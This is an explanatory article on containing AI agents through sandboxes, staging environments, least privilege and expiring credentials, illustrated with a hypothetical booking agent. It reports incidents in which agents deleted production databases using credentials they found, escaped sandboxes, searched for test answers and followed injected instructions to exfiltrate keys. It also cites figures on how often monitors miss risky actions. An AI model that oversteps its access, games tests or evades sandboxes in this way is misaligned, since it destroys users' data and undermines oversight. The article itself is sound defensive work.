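# Sandboxes, staging and temporary credentials for AI agents

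## Why agents need test environments and expiring credentials

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a web service. The tools act on real systems, so a mistake by the model, or an attack on it, can delete records or send private data to a stranger within seconds. Engineers limit the damage in two main ways. They run the agent's actions in an isolated environment, or on a copy of the real system, before those actions reach anything customers depend on. They also give the agent credentials that permit very little and soon expire. A credential, such as a password, is a secret or signed statement that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Both practices are older than agents, but agents make them more important.

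A hypothetical company sells hotel rooms online and has a maintenance agent that corrects faulty bookings. The agent does 200 tasks a day. Each task takes 20 minutes, and the agent needs to read the bookings database and write to one table. That is 4,000 minutes of work in a 1,440-minute day, so on average nearly three tasks are running at any moment, and nobody at the company watches them all.

### From the model to the live database

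A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results, turns that text into actions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and trace the loop step by step. For the booking agent, one turn of it goes roughly like this:

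1. The harness assembles a list of messages: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything saved from earlier sessions, and the task itself (a guest paid for one room and the booking shows two). It sends the list to the model.
2. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a database command that would change one row.
3. The harness parses the text and starts the tool. If the tool runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that enforces limits on the files, processes and network a program can reach, those limits take effect now. An attempt to open a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden address fails.
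4. The command reaches the database together with a token, a credential that in this case expires by itself. The database checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that its scope, the actions and resources it permits, covers the command. If not, the database rejects the command.
5. The harness adds the result to the list of messages, and the model picks its next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of steps.

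The sandbox and the token stop different things. If a destructive database command is sent over a permitted connection, the sandbox lets it through, and only the token's scope can block it. The sandbox is still needed to protect files on the machine where the tool runs, because the token doesn't cover them. Neither check depends on the model's judgment.

### A copy is not a cage

Engineers call the live systems and data that real users depend on "production". A staging environment is a copy or imitation of production where they try changes first. The British government's guidance for its digital teams, *Working in pre-production environments*, requires thorough testing in a staging environment that replicates production "as closely as possible" before any release.

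A staging environment imitates the production system, while a sandbox enforces limits on what an agent can do. People often confuse the two because both offer a safe place to try things, but either can exist without the other. *How we contain Claude across products*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a sandbox that doesn't imitate another system. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs code in the company's chat service, it does so in an isolated container whose files last for one session.

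Staging without enforcement is the more dangerous combination, because it looks safe. Redgate's *The Staging Phase of Deployment* retells a story from before AI agents. A programmer preparing a mass mailing in staging filled in missing customer names with an insulting placeholder, then left the project. When a successor ran the test, the letters went to real customers, because the staging system held live addresses and nothing blocked outgoing mail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports on a developer whose agent, running with unrestricted rights, mistook production for the test environment and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of it. The test environment did not prevent the loss, because the agent also had access to production.

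If the booking company's staging environment holds invented bookings but connects to the real mail server, a test run can send cancellations to actual guests. If the company instead skips staging and gives the agent a well-built sandbox connected to the live database, the agent's first wrong correction changes a real booking.

### Older than agents

The oldest idea here is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), building on Saltzer's account of security in Multics, an early shared computer system. Their glossary also defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program access data while preventing it from releasing that data. The booking company has nearly the same problem, because its agent has to read the bookings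 and the company did not write the model that reads them.

Staging grew out of software releases. Microsoft's *What is the Staging Environment?*, documentation for an older generation of web servers, describes teams that edited a website in pre-production, approved the changes, and only then pushed them to live servers, some in other cities. The business case for staging is that a bad release can be expensive. Redgate says the British bank TSB's failed software launch in 2018 cost £330 million and argues that proper staging would have prevented the failure. Redgate sells database tools, so its claim about the cause deserves some caution.

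Cloud computing took up the older idea of temporary credentials. On 3 August 2011, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2011), introduced credentials with configurable expiry and permissions. They could never carry more permissions than the account that issued them, and they lasted between 1 and 36 hours. That is long by current standards, since even one hour is three times as long as a booking task would take. AWS's launch blog post compared the service to a hotel, where the owner has a master key and the staff have badges for the areas they work in. Guests stay too briefly for the hotel to rely on getting badges back, so the front desk gives each of them a card that opens one room and later stops working. A year later, AWS (2012) extended the idea from people to programs, so that a machine launched with a given role received its access keys automatically.

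Governments now recommend the combination for agents. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as the document is titled, advises organisations to test agents in sandbox environments before production. Among the prerequisites for using agents at all, it lists replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. (It uses "sandbox" loosely there. A place to test behaviour could be a cage, a copy or both.)

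### What agents change

Ordinary automation has held credentials and altered live data for decades. But a nightly script does the same things every night, so an engineer can read it in advance and grant exactly the permissions it needs. An agent picks its actions at run time. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a written "skill", a description of how to do some job, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context. The booking company therefore cannot list its agent's actions in advance and can only limit which actions are possible.

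Agents also read text written by strangers and may obey it. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where an agent will read them. For example, most booking systems have a field for special requests that any guest can fill in. An attacker could use it to request that the "maintenance system" export the day's bookings to a web address, and this would reach the model the same way as a harmless request for a quiet room. Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, because both arrive as natural language in one context.

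An agent that comes across a credential may use it to complete its task, even where a person would usually know not to use a colleague's key. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that use credentials they happen to find or mistake a shared resource for a test one, and the company's internal incident log includes attempted migrations on a production database. Udinmwen's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its settings file, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. Hyrax's *9 seconds to delete production* (2026) describes another incident without an attacker, at the software company PocketOS, where an agent on a staging task found a powerful token in an unrelated file and erased the production database.

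Speed makes all of this worse. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an agent that allegedly deleted files at that rate, more than 450 a second. The six agencies warn that agent processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". At that pace, more than half the files would be gone by the time a person noticed the problem after a minute.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks into three sources. The first is user misuse, which includes carelessness as well as malice. A user might run a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to bypass an annoying check. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company thinks better models still pose this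 risk because, although they make fewer obvious errors, they are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The third is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

At the booking company, a hurried employee might tell the agent to clear out "old" bookings without saying which. The agent might decide by itself that the quickest way to fix a corrupted record is to delete the customer it belongs to. Or a guest might hide an instruction to delete data in a special request. In each case, the agent sends the database a delete command. If the agent's token allows changes to only one table, a command to delete customers fails regardless of what prompted it, because the database checks only whether the token permits the command.

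Training and instructions make a bad action less likely. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, who build an agent at Microsoft that looks after cloud systems, assume that it will eventually do the wrong thing, through an attack or on its own. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) argue that a prompt can state what the agent should do but cannot guarantee what it will do. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find the same idea under several names across recent agent designs: safety improves when the system's structure enforces the boundaries instead of leaving them to prompts alone.

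None of the measured failure rates is zero, though some are low. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded on a prompt injection benchmark about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic's automatic check on risky commands missed about 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. By August 2026 Willison was citing a newer figure for the same check, which would still have let 11% of cases through. Human approval is not obviously better. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and the company found that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each. If each of 200 booking tasks a day involved 30 tool calls, approving every call would mean 6,000 decisions a day.

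The clearest evidence for limiting an agent's environment comes from an exercise that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine set-up work but included a step telling Claude to read the employee's file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping the file out of reach. The exercise tested only one prompt and one product, but a company has little reason to exaggerate this kind of result about its own model.

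### Fewer failures, or smaller ones

Anthropic splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The most damage a single failure could do is called the blast radius. The company observes that better training has made failures less likely, while each new kind of access increases the blast radius.

A more reliable model is worth having because it fails less often, but it doesn't limit the damage a single failure can do. Suppose, for illustration, that one booking task in 10,000 goes badly wrong and the company runs 73,000 tasks a year. It should expect about seven such failures a year. A model ten times as reliable would bring the average below one a year, but the chance of at least one would still be about 52%. If the agent has a password for the whole database, the worst case with either model is losing all of it. A token that can write to only one table for 20 minutes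 limits the worst case to damage to that table, plus a leak of every booking the agent can read unless the sandbox stops it from sending data out.

Limits on an agent are only as good as their implementation. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four popular open-source agents, and at least some worked against every agent. Sandboxing blocked the related attacks where developers had implemented it correctly, but minor mistakes let an attacker change the configuration of IronClaw, the one agent of the four built mainly for security. Limits also make agents less useful. Anthropic's single-session container has a minimal blast radius partly because Claude can do so little from inside it.

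Sources disagree about how much access is acceptable under such a ceiling. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that organisations now lose enough by not deploying them to favour adoption, provided that engineers can cap the damage. The booking agent fits Anthropic's position much better than the agencies' because it handles guests' personal details and writes to live records. Even with a perfectly enforced token, it could ruin one table, and the harm would depend on what else in the company relies on that table.

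## Listing what the agent can reach and damage

To limit the damage an agent could do, engineers first need to list every credential, file and network path it can reach. For each entry, they record which actions it permits, where it works (staging, production or both), whether those actions can be undone, and the worst damage they could cause.

The list has to include what the agent could find as well as what the company gave it. An agent with a shell can open any file that its user account can open, and old scripts and settings files often hold passwords. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, counts "any credentials reachable from the agent's execution context" among the things that need protecting. The safest way to build the list is for an engineer to start the environment exactly as the harness would for a real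 task, search everything readable, and then check with each service what the credentials found there permit. The last step is needed because a credential's intended purpose is a poor guide to what it can do.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on 25 April 2026 that an agent had deleted the production database the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives the date as 24 April.

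The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The request deleted the live database on the volume and the volume's attached backups in nine seconds. Crane was watching the agent at the time, according to The Guardian's *Claude AI Agent’s Confession After Deleting a Firm’s Entire Database* (2026).

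When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns, so the "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence that the rules were in place, since Crane says they match both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own.

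On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the deleted data that weekend, though some coverage omits this. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Human error caused much of the delay. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating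 Guardrails*, that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the ticket.

Crane blamed both suppliers, Railway more than Cursor. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which level of access to choose. Cursor appears to have said nothing in public. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and ABC News had asked both for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's earlier documentation, which advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production.

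### Five conditions

The loss depended on five conditions, and a different control would have removed each:

- **The agent could read the token.** A sandbox containing only the files for the staging task would have kept it out of reach.
- **The token permitted far more than its purpose.** With a scope limited to domain changes, Railway's API would have rejected the deletion.
- **The token worked in production.** A token valid only in staging could not have touched the live volume. But this one presumably had to work in production to manage the company's live domains, so the practical fix was to keep production tokens out of any place where an agent does staging work.
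- **The API asked for no confirmation.** Crane wants a check that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough, because an agent can do that too. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use.
- **The backups shared the volume's fate.** Backups in a separate account, under a different credential, would have survived. The deletion would still have interrupted the service, but PocketOS could have restored recent data itself.

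Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab says this token had the broadest access available, and that others could be limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Both accounts may be partly right, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works but mentions none on what it can do there. A token confined to PocketOS's production project might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. An engineer who listed such a token in an inventory only as a "project token" would miss that risk.

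Expiry alone would not have saved PocketOS, since the agent needed a working token for only a few seconds.

The two companies also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups", and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Either way, the person trying to restore the service that Saturday saw no available backups.

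Whether an action is reversible can depend on how the agent performs it. Railway's dashboard let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, while its API deleted volumes at once. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee explained in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. An inventory that listed volume deletion as reversible would therefore have been correct for someone using the dashboard but wrong for an agent using the API. Railway later extended the window to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May.

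### Overreach on ordinary tasks

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things nobody asked for when no attacker is involved, which helps show whether PocketOS was a freak accident. The paper calls an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads a place marked as sensitive, such as a folder of keys.

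In one test scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old settings file but is the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested also deleted the credentials.

The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 trials across four coding agents and six models, with the agents' permission prompts switched off. They included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. During each trial they recorded both shell commands and the agent's internal file operations, because shell logs alone would miss many edits. They then applied fixed rules to judge whether the agent had overstepped. A person rechecked 50 trials and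 found that the rules had flagged every real case, but about a quarter of the flagged trials were false alarms, all of one type.

The study's best-known figure, 17.1%, comes from a smaller experiment on 76 scenarios. Each had two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. Rashidi's survey wrongly describes this as benign actions at rates "up to 17.1%". The tasks were benign, but some of the actions destroyed data, and 17.1% was not the maximum. Another model reached 21.1% in the same experiment, and rates in the main benchmark ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

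Stating the limits in the prompt takes little effort and probably helps, but how much it helps is less clear. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other details at random, the effect for the same agent and model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Even with the limits stated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped them in 3.9% of the scenarios in the smaller set.

The surrounding software seemed to matter more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of trials inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to stop and ask. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes that difference harder to rely on. It found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 trials, and the worst pairing, at 57.20%, was OpenHands with a newer model, GLM-5. *SNARE* steered its trials towards scenarios that caused trouble, added pressure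 to the prompts or files, and counted any unrequested file addition or deletion, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. Neither do those of the first study, which planted a trap in every scenario. But one of *SNARE*'s examples closely resembles PocketOS. Asked to write a database migration, all four agents opened a nearby settings file and copied live production credentials into their output.

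If the booking company's agent handles 200 tasks a day, even the lowest rate in the first benchmark, 0.2%, would mean that it overreaches in one task every two and a half days. Rashidi points out that permission systems are not built to catch this, because the agents had permission for every action they took. A permission check can confirm that the agent may delete files, but not that the user wanted a particular file deleted. Whoever writes the inventory therefore has to assume that the agent might at some point take any action on the list.

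### The booking agent's inventory

Suppose an engineer at the booking company logs in to the agent's environment before adding any limits, and finds five things worth listing.

| Within reach | Permits | Works in | Can the company undo it? | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password (given) | Reading and changing every table | Production | Only back to last night's backup | A day of bookings lost, the rest offline during the restore |
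| Cloud key in an old set-up script (found) | Deleting servers, databases and backups | Staging and production | No | All bookings and backups lost together |
| Mail service key in a settings file (found) | Emailing any guest | Production | No | Every guest gets a false cancellation |
| Working folder (given) | Changing and deleting files | The agent's machine | Yes, from a fresh copy | One task's work lost |
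| Open internet connection (left on by default) | Sending data to any address | Anywhere | No | Every guest's details leaked |

The agent only has to read bookings and write to one table, so it doesn't need the cloud key or the mail key, and the company can remove both the same day. The cloud key is comparable to the PocketOS token, and the company would have missed that key if it had listed only the access it meant to give the agent.

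The engineer also has to consider the rows together. An agent that can only read bookings cannot change them, but if it also has an open internet connection, it can leak them, and nobody can reverse a leak. Likewise, last night's backup protects the company from a bad database command only if the agent cannot use the cloud key to delete the backup.

Most of the work of an inventory is keeping it current. If each of the 200 daily tasks starts from the same clean image (a saved copy of the environment), one inventory covers them all until somebody changes the image or the permissions behind a credential. If the agent runs on an employee's laptop, the inventory is out of date as soon as the employee saves another password.

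### Free, rehearsed, approved or forbidden

The inventory gives the company a rule for sorting actions. For each one, the engineer asks three questions in order:

1. Does the job need this action? If it doesn't, the action is forbidden.
2. Could the company fully reverse the action by itself? If it couldn't, a person has to approve the action first.
3. Does the action change production? If it does, the agent rehearses it in staging first. If it doesn't, the agent is free to go ahead.

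Deleting a backup is forbidden because it fails the first question. If the company later wants the agent to email guests about corrections, each email needs approval because nobody can unsend it. Correcting one booking is reversible if the company saves the old values, so the agent rehearses it. The agent can freely edit files in the working folder, and can freely read bookings once the company has closed the open connection.

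To forbid an action, the company should remove the credential or permission that the action requires. A list of banned commands is much weaker. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public code, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

One tool can fall into several classes. For their benchmark, Qu and colleagues listed 55 kinds of action and marked each as needing explicit permission always, never, or only when destructive. For example, they treated pushing code to a side branch as within scope, but not pushing it to the main branch. The booking agent has the same problem with database updates. A command meant to correct one booking can overwrite every booking if a single condition is missing, so the company should classify "change one row" and "change many rows" separately.

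The second question includes the words "by itself" because a team can't count on a supplier to rescue its data. PocketOS got its data back when Railway's chief executive stepped in. In March 2026, as Chandler reports, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses. AWS restored it within 24 hours, after the founder, Alexey Grigorev, had upgraded to a plan with faster support. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion.

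Measures like Grigorev's cost money and use storage, but they can make an irreversible action reversible, and the agent can then rehearse it without waiting for a person. The daily test matters as much as the backups, because the company should treat a deletion as permanent until someone has successfully restored the data.

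## Choosing how to isolate the code an agent runs

The booking company can delete the stray keys from its agent's machine, but it needs a sandbox to keep the agent away from any password someone saves there later. The four main ways to build a sandbox differ most in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory, processes and the network, and other programs request access to them through system calls. The kernel often enforces the sandbox's limits too, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw from inside the sandbox may be able to remove those limits.

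### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest sandbox is a normal process with fewer rights. The harness starts a process, applies a set of rules to it, and only then lets it run the agent's command. Any program the command starts inherits these rules.

macOS has a built-in system for this, Seatbelt. Linux has several tools that engineers often combine. Bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the machine, using a kernel feature (namespaces) that hides outside files, processes and networks. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or write and which network ports it can connect to. Seccomp filters system calls, so that a process cannot make the ones it has no use for.

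*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name that splits enforcement between Landlock and seccomp. Sandlock turns every rule it can settle in advance, such as a list of readable folders, into a kernel rule. Other decisions depend on details that appear only when the command runs, such as the exact address it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or performs it on the command's behalf. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. The developers report only ten checks, all of which came out as the rules required.

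These rules all rely on the kernel that the whole machine shares. A flaw in it could expose everything on the machine, which on a developer's laptop includes source code and keys. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop, and recommend using a virtual machine when hostile customers share hardware. Process rules work best for an agent that runs many short commands on its user's own computer.

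### Containers

A container packages a program with its libraries and settings, so it runs in the same environment on any machine. Linux uses namespaces to restrict what the program can see, and control groups to limit how much memory and processor time it can use. But the program still runs directly on the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects them all.

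Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. They tested one of these, Daytona, in its container form and found the same kernel version inside the container as on the server. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger could therefore be exploited from inside the container until someone patched the server. They also found no seccomp filter on Daytona's container process, although Docker, a widely used container system, normally supplies one.

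Software that starts containers can itself have flaws. Rashidi confirmed one from 2024, since patched, in runc, which Docker uses to start containers. The flaw let a crafted container reach the host's files. Rashidi's survey also reports that capable models can find and exploit weaknesses in badly configured containers.

A container is still a reasonable choice for a company's own agent on a server that holds nothing else of value, because an attacker who escaped it would gain little, but it is a poor choice for running strangers' code next to other customers' data.

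### gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, adds a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, or in "user space". When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it, and a component named the Sentry carries it out with its own version of Linux's functions. Another component, the Gofer, handles files. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that every container gets its own Sentry, written largely in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

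A flaw in the host's kernel becomes harder to reach, because the agent's code deals with the Sentry and the Sentry can make only a limited set of system calls to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84. They also looked at 14 features associated with past kernel attacks and container escapes, and found 5 of them reachable in gVisor, compared with 11 in Daytona. (An attacker who can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it.)

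gVisor's extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, and Wang and Zheng note that some build tools depend on Linux details that gVisor may not reproduce. gVisor suits servers that run code for many customers, where a shared kernel would be too risky and a full virtual machine for each job would be too slow.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which a program called a hypervisor provides. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts faster. For example, Firecracker, which AWS built for its Lambda service, keeps the network and disk devices but drops features such as USB and graphics.

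If the agent's code exploits a flaw in the VM's kernel, it gains control of only that VM. To reach the host, it would also have to break through the hypervisor. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) gives this as the reason for building a Mac sandbox on microVMs, and notes that commercial services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use them too. MicroVMs suit untrusted code and users who can't judge what the code does.

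A microVM product can still be badly configured. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, E2B, which uses Firecracker, left 7 of the 14 features reachable. Another microVM product, Arrakis, left 12, one more than the container, partly because it exposed a device the agent's code didn't need. Updates can also be slow. By May 2026, the version of E2B that customers host themselves had gone 399 days without changing its default copy of Firecracker, and Arrakis had last updated its hypervisor in February 2025. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of boundary a product uses and which version of the underlying software it installs.

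### Start-up time and running overhead

The figures below come from three sources. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock and Docker on a workstation, measuring start-up time with a one-line command and running speed with a Redis database. *Nanvix* (2026) timed gVisor and Firecracker on a server, from the moment a request arrived until a newly started web program answered it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead for agents in healthcare.

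| Boundary | Typical start-up | Running overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | 5 ms added | None measurable on the database |
| Container (Docker) | About 260 ms | Database ran at 76% of normal speed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | 161 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection, 20–40% on sequential file reads |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 1,055 ms from scratch, 69 ms from a snapshot | A tiny web request took 0.24 ms instead of 0.12 ms |

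A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. The rows are only roughly comparable, because start-up time depends heavily on what the tester counts. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds, without the network set-up and first answer that *Nanvix* includes. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc alone at 44 ms on a single virtual processor, far less than a full Docker start. *Sandlock* and *Nanvix* also each present a new system, which gives their developers some reason to prefer tests where the older tools look slow.

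Runtime overhead matters little for most agents because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. *ActPlane* (2026) measured the overhead of a tool that checks an agent's actions against operating-system rules. With 32 rules loaded, the checks added 1.9% to a replay of an agent's work and 6.5% to compiling the Linux kernel, which involves no waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* describes gVisor's few extra milliseconds per connection as negligible when the model takes between half a second and three seconds to respond.

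Start-up time matters more, but only if starts are frequent. If the booking company starts a new microVM from scratch for each of its 200 daily tasks, the starts take about three and a half minutes a day, less than 0.1% of the agent's working time. Starting one for every tool call, at 30 calls per task, would take about an hour and three quarters a day. Process rules would add only 30 seconds for the same 6,000 calls. The company should therefore start one microVM per task, or use gVisor if its servers don't support virtualisation, and delete the whole environment when the task ends.

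Woirhaye, Faticanti and colleagues (2026) found something similar for energy in *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler*. Across 1,401 configurations, the environments differed mainly in the energy they used to boot and shut down, so the choice of environment mattered only for short jobs.

The table leaves out the time it takes to load libraries and data, which can be longer than the boot itself. The tests used almost empty programs, but a real task may need both. *Readie* (2026) argues that this loading is a large part of why agents' sandboxes start slowly, and that images put together by hand often lack something, which the agent then has to download in the middle of a task. The booking company can avoid most of this delay by including the database client and other tools in its image, since every task needs the same ones.

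### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these boundaries in three products. Willison (2026) summarised the company's account of them on 30 May. The comparison is useful because the products use much the same model but have different users and keep files in different places.

The chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code has no access to the user's computer, so the main danger is that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or the company's own systems. gVisor deals with that risk with moderate overhead. Much of the security work before launch went into the network settings and internal services around the container, because those parts were new, while gVisor and seccomp had already faced skilled attackers for years.

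Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it has to work with the developer's own files and tools. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve commands, reasoning that they can read a shell command and judge the risk. Approval proved unreliable within weeks, so Anthropic added a process sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* notes that this sandbox also saves developers from having to start and manage a container.

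Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop. Many of its users have never used a shell and can't sensibly approve shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. It chose a full local VM with its own kernel and files. The VM can access the folder the user picks and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. Two of Cowork's six main protections work from outside the VM's kernel and would still work if Claude gained complete control inside the VM.

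The first version of Cowork ran the agent loop inside the VM, so no program outside could exempt a command from isolation. This was stricter than Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. An injected instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without protection. But running the loop inside the VM also meant that Cowork stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault.

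Anthropic says this weakened security only slightly, because the VM still controls which files and networks the code can reach. That holds as long as everything risky happens inside the VM. The company also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. These programs give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Some have to communicate with other software on the user's computer. The VM no longer limits them, so Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

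The booking company should also keep its harness outside the VM, so that the harness can record the failure and try again if a VM fails to start. But every tool that acts on files or runs code has to do so inside the VM, or the VM's isolation does not apply to it.

### Which files to share

An agent usually needs some files from outside its sandbox. Engineers provide them by mounting a folder, which makes it appear among the sandbox's own files. The safest choice is to mount nothing and let the agent work on files that disappear with the sandbox. The booking agent needs almost no mounted files, because its real work is in the database.

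Where an agent does need a folder, Cowork offers three modes. Read-only suits reference material, such as the booking company's rules for corrections. Read-write suits a folder whose contents the agent has to change. The third mode, read-write without deletion, prevents the agent from deleting files while tidying a folder, but it can still overwrite them with useless content, so the company would need a backup in either writing mode.

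Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, it can mount a code project read-only and give the agent a private copy to edit. The user then chooses which changes to bring back. The agent can't change the original, but it can still read everything in it, including password files kept out of version control. Sandlock can do something similar for a single command, storing its file changes separately so that the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them.

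Sandboxes often allow broad read access by default. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only inside the working folder but can read the whole computer, apart from some blocked folders. Those settings would probably not have stopped an agent from reading a token in an unrelated file, like the one in the PocketOS incident. A user can block reading in the entire home folder and then allow it only in the current project.

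Links can expose files outside the folders an agent is allowed to use. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a sandbox that checks the path before following the link can miss that the target is outside an allowed folder. Anthropic therefore advises developers to resolve links first and then check the final location. Docker Sandboxes doesn't follow symbolic links that lead outside the shared folder, but Docker warns that hard links remain a problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it has no separate destination to check, and editing the file under one name changes it under both.

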